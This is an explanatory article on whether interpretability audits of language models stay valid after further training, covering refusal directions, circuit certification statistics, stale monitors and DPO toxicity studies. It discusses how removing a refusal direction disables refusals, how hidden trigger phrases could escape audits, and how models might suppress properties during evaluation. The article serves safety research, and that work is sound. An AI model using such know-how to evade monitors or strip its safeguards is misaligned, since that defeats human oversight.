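# Do Interpretability Audits Remain Valid After Further Training or Fine-Tuning?

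## What an interpretability audit claims and how training can undo it

In an interpretability audit, researchers examine the internal workings of a neural network and draw a conclusion about how it produces some behaviour. For example, if ordinary tests show that a chatbot refuses 98% of requests for help with a crime, an audit aims to establish what inside the model those refusals depend on. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides work in this field into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

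Auditors examine one version of a model, but developers usually keep changing it afterward. They train it further, adapt it to new products or compress it to run more cheaply, so users may get a different version from the one the auditors studied. Whether the audit's conclusion still holds depends on the kind of conclusion and on how the later changes affected the model.

### Inside a language model

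A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts those strengths when the model makes mistakes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

Weights stay fixed while a model is in use. Activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input, change with every prompt. Most large language models are transformers, and in a transformer each token position has its own running list of activations, often several thousand numbers long, called the residual stream. Every layer $\ell$ adds to this list:

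$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from some token positions to others. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the content of each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel between these components. Because their contributions add up, an auditor can examine what any one head or MLP contributed.

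Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers frequently look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of activations, and the projection of $h$ onto it measures how strongly the pattern is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of these directions. It approximates each activation vector $h$ as $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and almost all entries of $z$ are zero. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one concept.

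A probe is a simpler tool, a small and usually linear classifier that researchers fit on labelled examples to predict some property of the input from the activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but Barez and colleagues stress that the model may never use it.

Researchers intervene in the model's computation to find out what it uses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If inserting an activation from the first prompt into the run on the second moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries the information that separates the two cases. Ablation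 is a cruder intervention. Researchers remove a component or direction and check whether the model performs worse.

Repeated interventions can isolate a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's task performance that the circuit reproduces when the rest of the model is disabled. If the whole model answers 90 of 100 test questions and the circuit alone answers 72, faithfulness is 80%. Many researchers call a circuit faithful only if removing it also destroys the behaviour.

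### Kinds of update

An update is any change to a model's weights or numerics after the audit. Updates are routine because developers build models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes training stages that each start from the checkpoint produced by the previous one. An audit of any checkpoint but the last therefore applies to an earlier version of the finished model. Developers also often fine-tune deployed models to keep them current.

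In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Continued pretraining applies the same objective to more text, often from a specialised field such as law or code. Some developers add a longer phase of this kind before they train the model's conversational behaviour, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) calls this phase midtraining.

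Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good responses to instructions and trains the model to give those responses higher probability. Preference tuning uses comparisons in which people mark one of two answers as better. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) compares two common ways to train on these judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict the human judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Reinforcement learning also works without human judges when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. The model then learns from its own successes and failures.

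Two other kinds of update, LoRA and quantization, are easy to overlook. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, $W' = W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, but the product can still change every entry of the matrix. Quantization, in its simplest form, uses no new training data. It stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to one of a few available values. It is meant to save memory, not to change behaviour, but the resulting network has different weights from the one that was audited.

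### Four types of audit claim

An audit claim is a specific conclusion about a model's internals, drawn from evidence gathered on one checkpoint. Refusal makes a convenient example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced the refusal of harmful requests to one direction in each of 13 open chat models. The direction is a difference of averages,

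$$r = \text{mean activation on harmful requests} - \text{mean activation on harmless requests}$$

and it passed two causal tests. With the direction removed from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and with the direction added they refused harmless ones. The picture is somewhat simplified. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of refusal, each with a direction of its own.

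Suppose an auditor runs this analysis on checkpoint A of a chat model, and the developer then updates the model to checkpoint B. The audit report could contain four types of claim.

*A mechanism exists.* The auditor might write that there is some direction whose removal stops the model from refusing at least nine in ten harmful requests. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of claim existential. Any one direction that works is enough to establish it.

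*A mechanism sits in these components.* A stronger claim is that the direction $r$, at layer 14, controls refusal and that three named attention heads write it there. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) makes a well-known claim of this type, attributing a small grammatical task in the model GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

An audit may claim that *no mechanism of a given kind exists*, for example that nothing in the model switches refusal off when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. This is often the claim people most want for safety, but it is the hardest to support because the auditor has to rule out every candidate mechanism. Behavioural tests do not establish it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural assurance, points out that a model that suppresses a property during evaluation can leave the same behavioural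 trace as a model without it.

*An instrument works at a stated accuracy.* The auditor may turn $r$ into a monitor, which projects each request's activations onto $r$ and raises an alarm if the projection exceeds a threshold. The auditor then claims that, on a particular test set, the monitor catches, say, 95% of harmful requests and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones.

### What an update can do to each claim

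The best case is persistence, where the same components perform the same function after the update. In checkpoint B, the three heads still write $r$ and refusal still depends on it, so the existence and location claims remain true. This does not support the claim about a secret phrase, since the update could have added a new trigger elsewhere in the network while leaving the refusal direction intact.

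In replacement, the model still does the same job, but with different components or a different method. For example, checkpoint B might refuse as often as A did, but use a different direction that other heads write at layer 20. A user would notice no change, but the location claim would be false and a monitor built on $r$ would probably be useless. The existence claim would still hold, because some direction still controls refusal. It would fail if the model now spread that control over many directions, with no single direction controlling refusal.

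Repurposing means that a component or feature survives but becomes active in other situations or serves another function. For example, the developer might fine-tune the model for medical use and teach it to decline questions when it lacks a patient's records. If the model also uses $r$ for these refusals, removing $r$ still stops the old refusals, so the causal claims hold, but the monitor now raises alarms over harmless questions about dosage.

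An update can also cause addition, the creation of a mechanism that did not exist at the time of the audit. If contaminated training data introduced a trigger phrase, the absence claim would become false, but the other three would still hold, at least on requests without the phrase. A benign addition can also make a claim false. If safety training gives the model a second, independent route to refusal, removing $r$ no longer stops the model from refusing, so a claim that rested on that test becomes false even though the original route is intact.

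Finally, the auditor's tool may be at fault. A stale instrument is a frozen probe or dictionary that no longer reads the updated model correctly, whether or not the underlying mechanism changed. Suppose harmful requests typically score 10 on a monitor whose threshold is 8, and fine-tuning rotates the model's refusal direction by 40 degrees without changing its length. The old monitor now scores the same requests at $10 \times \cos 40°$, or about 7.7, and raises no alarm. Yet the same heads may still write the signal, the same later layers may still act on it, and the model may refuse exactly as before.

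| Outcome | Some direction controls refusal | $r$, written by three named heads, controls refusal | No secret phrase switches refusal off | The monitor catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | True | True | Unsettled | Probably true, but other activations may have shifted |
| Replacement | True if one new direction took over | False | Unsettled | Probably false |
| Repurposing | True | True, but $r$ now has a second role | Unsettled | Catch rate may hold while false alarms rise |
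| Addition | True unless there is now a second route to refusal | True unless there is now a second route to refusal | False if the new mechanism is such a trigger | True for the old route only |
| Stale instrument | Depends on the mechanism | Heads may be right while the recorded $r$ is out of date | Depends on the mechanism | False |

These outcomes can occur together. In particular, a stale instrument can accompany any of the others, because it concerns how a tool relates to a model, while persistence, replacement, repurposing and addition concern only the model.

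### A false claim and expired evidence

Much of the literature conflates two questions about an audit after an update: whether the claim is still true, and whether the old evidence still supports it. The notation of He and colleagues helps separate them. They write a claim as $F(\theta) > c$, where $\theta$ is the mechanism, $F$ is a measurable quantity and $c$ is a threshold. For the existence claim about refusal, $F$ is the share of harmful requests on which removing the best direction stops the refusal, and $c$ is 0.9. An update replaces $\theta_A$ with $\theta_B$. The claim is true of the new model, checkpoint B, if $F(\theta_B) > c$, whether or not anyone has measured $F(\theta_B)$.

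The evidence consists of experiments on checkpoint A. It remains a correct record of A, but it supports a conclusion about B only if we also assume that the update left $F$ on the same side of the threshold. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not apply to other checkpoints of the same model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditing systems should trace the assumptions, evidence and experiments on which each claim depends. Those assumptions should include the one linking A to B, which is easy to leave unstated.

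A claim can therefore be true even when the evidence for it no longer applies. If a developer rounds the weights to 8 bits, refusal very likely still depends on $r$, but nobody has checked by removing $r$ from the rounded model. The remedy is to repeat the test on that model. If the claim is false, it needs to be retracted, and any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that relied on it loses one of its premises.

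Quick checks do not distinguish these situations. An auditor would see an unchanged refusal rate under both persistence and replacement. If the monitor's accuracy drops, the instrument claim is false for checkpoint B, but refusal itself may or may not work differently. Measuring how far the refusal direction has rotated is not enough either. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes a direction's size and rotation, which describe its geometry, from its causal role, which requires ablation to test. Auditors can learn more by extracting a new direction from checkpoint B, removing it, and checking whether the refusals stop. They can also study the difference between A and B directly, an approach called model diffing, for which Barez and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 work.

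This confusion does the most harm when an audit claims that something is absent. If an auditor runs the old dictionary on checkpoint B and finds no sign of a trigger, the model may be clean or the dictionary may no longer work, and the output is the same in both cases. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) requires a positive control to pass on the same loaded checkpoint before a clean verdict counts. The paper deals with a different kind of audit of sequence models, but the rule fits this one too. In the refusal example, the auditor would first have to show that the dictionary still detects something known to be present in B.

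## Statistical theory: what a finite audit can establish about a mechanism

The number of experiments needed to renew a claim for checkpoint B depends heavily on the claim. He et al. worked out how many experiments an auditor needs to keep the risk of a false assertion below a chosen level, and which claims a given kind of experiment cannot settle at all. They checked the theory on small networks whose mechanisms they could calculate exactly, then applied it to language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

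### Information distance

In this theory, an audit is a series of trials. In each trial, the auditor picks an action from a fixed list, such as swapping the outputs of certain attention heads between two prompts, and records the result. After any trial, the auditor may stop and assert the claim $F(\theta) > c$. The auditor's stopping rule is a certificate of level $\alpha$ (usually 0.05) if, when the claim is false, the chance of ever asserting it is at most $\alpha$.

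Let $\theta$ be the model's real mechanism and $\theta'$ some other mechanism for which the claim would be false. If the two would give nearly the same results, the auditor needs many trials to tell them apart. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence an average trial provides against $\theta'$ when $\theta$ is the truth. The information distance $D^*$ is the evidence per trial against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, assuming that the auditor divides the trials among the available actions in the best way:

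$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta':\,F(\theta')\le c}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Here $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on action $a$, and $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of results that action $a$ produces under mechanism $\theta$. If a rule is certain to confirm a true claim eventually, the average number of trials it needs is at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*(\theta)}$$

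The numerator is the amount of evidence required. An error rate of 5% corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, so the auditor needs the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3 units of evidence. If each trial contributes 0.01 units against the closest alternative, the auditor needs at least 300 trials. He and colleagues also describe a procedure that needs a number of trials approaching this bound as the error rate $\alpha$ shrinks, even if the auditor knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand. At the usual 5% level, their audits of language models took a median of three times as many trials as the bound.

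### Experiments that cannot settle a claim

When $D^*$ is zero, some falsifying mechanism produces the same results as the real one, or there are falsifying mechanisms whose results come arbitrarily close. A valid certificate then confirms the true claim with probability at most $\alpha$, its permitted false-alarm rate, no matter how many trials are run.

He and colleagues built two four-unit networks. In the first, every unit reads the other three, so signals travel in loops, while in the second, signals pass along a chain in one direction. The output two steps after the input has exactly the same distribution in both. But the looped network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure of how much of a network's causal power is lost when it is cut into parts, and the chain has none. An auditor who only sets the input and reads that output can never certify that the first network is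 integrated, but one who also records one interior unit reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that no secret phrase switches refusal off. Suppose the auditor draws harmful requests at random and the model refuses all of them. To rule out a trigger that fires on one request in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million refusals, because $D^*$ is about $10^{-6}$. The claim that there is no trigger at all has falsifying mechanisms that fire arbitrarily rarely, so $D^*$ is zero and no finite number of refusals can establish it. Random prompts can only limit how often refusal fails, so the auditor needs a different kind of access or a narrower claim.

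### Why circuit size has edges

Circuit claims often take the form "these few components are enough". To measure this, He and colleagues used the grammatical task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, called indirect-object identification. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A second prompt, the donor, repeats Mary's name instead, so its correct answer is "John". The experimenters run the first prompt and patch a chosen set $S$ of attention heads, at the last token, with their outputs on the donor. The intervention succeeds if the model switches to the donor's answer. If $\mu_S$ is the success rate of the set $S$, then the circuit size at threshold $\tau$ is the size of the smallest set that beats the threshold:

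$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

Training changes $\mu_S$ gradually, but $M_\tau$ changes only by whole heads. If the best pair of heads falls from just above the threshold to just below it, the circuit size goes from two to at least three. In the theory, such a boundary is called an edge.

Models that perform equally well can need different numbers of components to do the same task. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, ten of them needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. They also compared six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, all between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the name task. OpenAI's original needed three heads, while the other five, which shared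 a training recipe and differed only in their random seed, needed two each.

A single model can also cross an edge during training. This happened in ten of the recurrent networks. In one of them, the smallest sufficient set shrank from four units to three while accuracy was 100% on both sides of the crossing. One of the language models crossed an edge twice in the second half of its training:

| Training step | Success rate of the best pair of heads | Heads needed at a 95% threshold |
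|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95.8% | 2 |
| 250,000 | 93.7% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 94.4% | 3 |
| 350,000 | 94.0% | 3 |
| 400,000 | 96.3% | 2 |

Task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout. An auditor who certified at step 200,000 that two heads suffice would have been wrong about the next three checkpoints and right about the last. The best pair's success rate moved by less than three percentage points, which is too little to show that the model replaced its mechanism. A claim with a sharp threshold can therefore become false after a small internal change that no accuracy test would reveal.

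### What a narrow gap costs

The distance to the threshold also determines how expensive a true claim is to certify. If the best set of components succeeds at rate $\tau + \Delta$, then for small gaps

$$D^* \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)}$$

and the cost grows as $1/\Delta^2$. Suppose an auditor certifies on checkpoint A that some set of three units carries the answer at least 90% of the time, and the best set actually manages 94%. After fine-tuning, the best set manages 91%. The claim is still true, but the gap has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 1, so certifying it again costs about $4^2 = 16$ times as much. He and colleagues ran simulated audits at these gaps in one of their recurrent networks:

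| Gap above the 90% threshold | Lower bound on interventions | Median number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

The measured increase from 4 points to 1 is nearer eighteenfold, because the formula is an approximation that improves as the gap gets smaller.

The audit report would read "three units suffice" in every row, so a reader could not tell a secure claim from one that the next update might overturn. Auditors should therefore publish the gap along with the claim. In the smallest language model He and colleagues audited, the audit used its full budget of 200,000 interventions on each of three claims at a 98% threshold without reaching a verdict. The sets tested most had succeeded on 98.04% to 98.10% of trials. Those claims may well be true, but the experiment could not establish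 them.

Most researchers simply test the candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report the best score. With hundreds of candidates, one often passes by luck. A claim that was false by half a percentage point still passed this test 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. If fine-tuning had pushed the best circuit just below the threshold, rerunning the old analysis would often miss the change.

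Auditors can estimate in advance how many interventions a certificate will require. For seven instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues used a pilot study to predict this number for each certificate and recorded the predictions before starting. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range. A developer could use the same method to plan the number of interventions for a re-audit.

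### Existence and absence have different prices

The existential claim about refusal holds if a single direction works. In five of the models, He and colleagues certified that removing some direction stops refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests, using between 120 and 200 live queries per model. These models refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests before the certified direction was removed, and at most 1.4% afterward. The team counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in its first 12 tokens, so the result does not measure how useful the models' answers are.

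Before making the live queries, the team generated between 2,760 and 4,680 responses per model, plus 1,200 for the pilot, to find good candidate directions. A re-audit might avoid most of this work. Mathematically, the auditor can propose a candidate on any grounds, provided that only queries made after the proposal count as evidence for it. The auditor of checkpoint B can therefore test checkpoint A's direction first. If that direction still works about as well as before, a couple of hundred queries should be enough to renew the claim. If it fails, the auditor has to search for a new one.

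A universal claim says that no candidate works, so the auditor must test them all. Its information distance satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D^*} = \sum_S \frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_S, \tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_S, \tau)$ compares a success rate of $\mu_S$ with one of $\tau$. The costs of the individual candidates add up. To establish that no pair of heads reaches 90%, He and colleagues needed between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model. That is about two for each pair, since most pairs fail every time and the auditor can quickly discard them. The total grows fast with the size of the sets. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs but about 6.3 million triples, so ruling out every triple at the same rate would take more than 12 million interventions.

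This matters most for claims of absence. To confirm absence in checkpoint B, an auditor has to re-test every failed candidate, because the update might have made any of them work. Even a complete re-test covers only the listed candidates. An auditor can list every pair of heads in a model, but not every phrase that might act as a trigger or every mechanism that might respond to one. A report of absence should therefore name the class of candidates the auditor ruled out, and readers should not extend the conclusion beyond that class.

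### Two analyses of the same checkpoint

Unlike an existential claim, a location claim depends on which circuit the auditor finds, and two analyses of the same checkpoint can name different components. Researchers usually compare circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 200 connections each that share 15 have an overlap of about 4%.

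The sample of prompts is one source of disagreement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the whole circuit search on each of 100 resampled datasets for a task, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The circuits varied under nearly every change they tried, including paraphrased prompts and different settings of the search method. Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When they calculated the causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, it still differed widely from one prompt to the next. The fast approximations that most circuit studies use added further error.

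Better methods can reduce the sampling problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits extracted from four samples of 1,000 prompts, all drawn from one pool. The circuits were more similar across samples with CEAP than with EAP-IG, a popular method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The CEAP circuits were about as faithful, so the extra stability did not come from selecting irrelevant connections. The paper also reports that different prompt templates activate different circuits, so an auditor who re-audits a model with new templates could find a new circuit even if the model has not changed.

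Changing the attribution method can alter a circuit more than changing the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with another attribution method, RelP, on six tasks and five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If an auditor used EAP-IG before an update and RelP after it, the change of method alone could make it look as if the whole mechanism had been replaced.

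A circuit's reproducibility also depends on its level of detail. Li and Subramani built a circuit for each prompt and measured how much of it consisted of parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6% for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% for circuits made of single neurons. The coarser circuits, though much easier to reproduce, reveal less, because disabling another task's circuit damaged performance almost as much as disabling the task's own. If such a circuit survives fine-tuning, this may only mean that the model still relies on the same general-purpose blocks.

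*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices affect the statement in an audit report. It analysed GPT-2 small on the name task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Among those circuits, the median pair shared 4% of its connections, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. About 48% of the statements placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late layers.

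The 73% figure probably overstates the disagreement between two careful auditors, because the settings allowed circuits of very different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, against 38% for random circuits. Agreeing on how to score a circuit would reduce disagreement more than agreeing on any other single setting, but the rate would still be 59%. Fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference. This is compatible with the findings of Méloux and colleagues, because they compared individual connections, while Mahale compared coarse statements about layers. The study covers one small model and one task, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

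Measurement choices can also make two checkpoints look more alike than they are. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared a standard model with a version trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The ten top-scoring attention heads in each model overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which ones made the top ten. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low throughout and sometimes close to chance.

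### A baseline for comparing checkpoints

An auditor needs to know how much the results vary on one checkpoint before attributing a difference between two checkpoints to training. Suppose the circuits from checkpoints A and B overlap by 0.55. If two analyses of A with fresh prompts produce circuits that overlap by 0.95, training probably changed something. If the two circuits from A overlap by only 0.60, most of the apparent change would have appeared without any training.

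The auditor should also repeat the analysis on B, because the amount of noise may change. When Li and Subramani followed the model OLMo-2-1B through pretraining, the share of components that recurred across prompts peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. A fair comparison also requires the same discovery method, prompt templates and rule for ties on both checkpoints, though the conclusion holds only for those choices.

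If the first audit identified a circuit, the auditor can skip the search and measure how well that circuit performs in B. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for such scores that remain valid even if the auditor checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The method requires the auditor to declare which inputs and interventions the score averages over. In one type of test, for example, each part of the proposed explanation has some probability of having its value replaced by the one from another input. A score at a probability of 0.1 supports a much weaker claim than the same score at 0.5. If the auditor changed that probability between A and B, the two scores would measure different things.

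Estimating a score to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 interventions by the simplest formula in Asiaee, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance. In Asiaee's experiments, intervals that adapt to the variance of the data reduced the number of interventions needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30. These intervals describe only the uncertainty in the score of one chosen circuit, so they do not resolve disagreements about which circuit to choose.

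### Tying a certificate to one set of weights

A developer can also make it obvious when evidence belongs to an older checkpoint. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proposes a certificate for each layer block of a transformer. It records how closely an extracted copy of the block reproduces the original on a set of prompts, and a cryptographic hash of the copy's weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Anyone with the files can recompute the measurements and the hashes. The certificate applies to one checkpoint, one set of prompts and one version of the software that runs the copy.

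If an update alters a block, its new weights no longer match the recorded hash, so the developer cannot mistake the old certificate for evidence about the new model. The check is deliberately strict enough that changing one weight in the last decimal place causes a mismatch, so a mismatch shows only that the old evidence no longer applies. A match is also limited evidence about the mechanism. In the experiments, Andric copied the original weights directly into the extracted blocks, so the small errors show that the copies run correctly, not how the blocks work.

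He and colleagues follow the same principle without hashes. They loaded their largest model with weights rounded to 4 bits and state that they audited the model as loaded. Their certificates for that model therefore do not cover the original 16-bit version.

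## Controlled experiments: mechanisms known before fine-tuning began

When fine-tuning makes a behaviour disappear from an ordinary language model, researchers rarely know what mechanism produced it, so they struggle to tell whether training destroyed the mechanism or only stopped it from having an effect. Controlled experiments avoid this problem because researchers first build a mechanism into a model, or locate one and test it causally, then train the model further and check what became of it. The founding studies, from 2023 and 2024, mostly used small models and found that fine-tuning tends to leave old mechanisms in place and add something small that changes their effect. Later work has revised parts of that account, especially for planted backdoors.

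### Counting letters with a known program

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with transformers that count letters. They built some with Tracr, a library that compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so they knew what every part did. They trained others on strings from a formal grammar, and those models had to learn to count.

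In the main experiment, the model could already count the letter *a*, and fine-tuning trained it to count *b* instead. Some or all of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could take a shortcut by counting the *a*'s and adding one. Models that had practised counting *b* in only one pretraining example in a thousand took the shortcut. They did well on test strings where it worked and badly on the others. Their accuracy at counting *a* collapsed, so a behavioural test would have suggested that they had lost that ability.

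To test whether the original capability had survived fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the original task. When the fine-tuning learning rate was low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*, while the ability to count *b* declined. Although the search favoured the old task, deleting a few neurons is very unlikely to create a counting routine from nothing. The routine must still have been there, with a small addition, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, that altered its output. If $C$ is the original capability, the fine-tuned model computes $g \circ C$, where the wrapper $g$ does something as simple as adding one.

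Two other findings supported this conclusion. A linear probe could still recover the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's intermediate activations. The compiled models attended only to the *a*'s before fine-tuning, and with a low learning rate they still attended to them afterward, even though the task was now to count *b*'s.

The result depends on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models at a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. At the higher rate, the probe became less accurate in models that had relied on the shortcut. In the compiled models, a higher rate changed the attention pattern only if the data offered no shortcut. Fine-tuning at a low rate therefore produces a wrapper when an existing ability is nearly good enough for the new task. Using a higher rate on a task that the old ability cannot solve may change the underlying mechanism.

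### How quickly a lost ability returns

Jain and colleagues also retrained the models to count *a* again and measured how long the ability took to return. As a control, they taught the same task to a model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining but had never counted *a*. The control needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the higher learning rate. Models whose pretraining had included plenty of both letters recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had relied on the shortcut took about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the control.

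They repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories. The models were pretrained on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned to stop writing them. The most effective method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. When the team then trained both models to write twists, the share rose to 56% in the fine-tuned model after 30 steps, compared with 31% in the control. The control had caught up after 3,000 steps. Only the speed of relearning showed that the fine-tuned model still had most of what it needed to write twists.

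### Preference tuning and toxic neurons

The letter-counting models are artificial, but researchers can run a similar experiment on an ordinary pretrained model if they locate a mechanism before the update. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers. Their method relies on the structure of the MLP blocks. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when the neuron is active, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream:

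$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, which is close to zero for an inactive neuron. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, then looked for the value vectors closest to the probe's direction. These vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting just one of them from the last layer's activations reduced the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

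DPO tuning on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations then lowered the model's toxicity score to 0.208, yet the weights hardly changed. Every group of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic value vectors were still there, but the model used them less often. Many tiny changes in earlier layers combined to shift the residual stream consistently away from the key vectors of the toxic neurons, so those neurons became less active and contributed less to the output.

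To confirm that the toxic vectors still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons respond more strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model's general fluency did not decline.

A later study that Lee co-authored, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), corrected part of this explanation. If DPO works by lowering the activations of the toxic neurons, then setting those neurons to their post-DPO activations in the original model should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. Yang and colleagues tried this with the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four models. It reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% or less in the other two.

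| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four larger groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across a very large number of neurons, with some writing slightly less in the toxic direction and others slightly more in the opposite one. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose shifts lowered toxicity into four groups, and patching all four reproduced most or all of DPO's effect. In two models, patching reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because the groups leave out the neurons whose shifts raised toxicity, which were 42% to 48% of the total.

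Yang and colleagues also found the value vectors almost unchanged after DPO, so an audit claim that certain neurons promote insults would have remained true. A claim that the tuned model is polite because those neurons are less active would be mostly wrong. Increasing the activation of seven of them is enough to undo the training, but the components that can restore a behaviour need not be the ones through which training suppressed it.

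### What safety fine-tuning adds

Refusal training has to change a model's responses to unsafe requests but not to safe ones. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how it does this. In their synthetic data, as in real requests, safety depends on the combination of task and object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe. Jain and colleagues trained small transformers to follow the synthetic instructions, then to refuse the unsafe combinations, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers.

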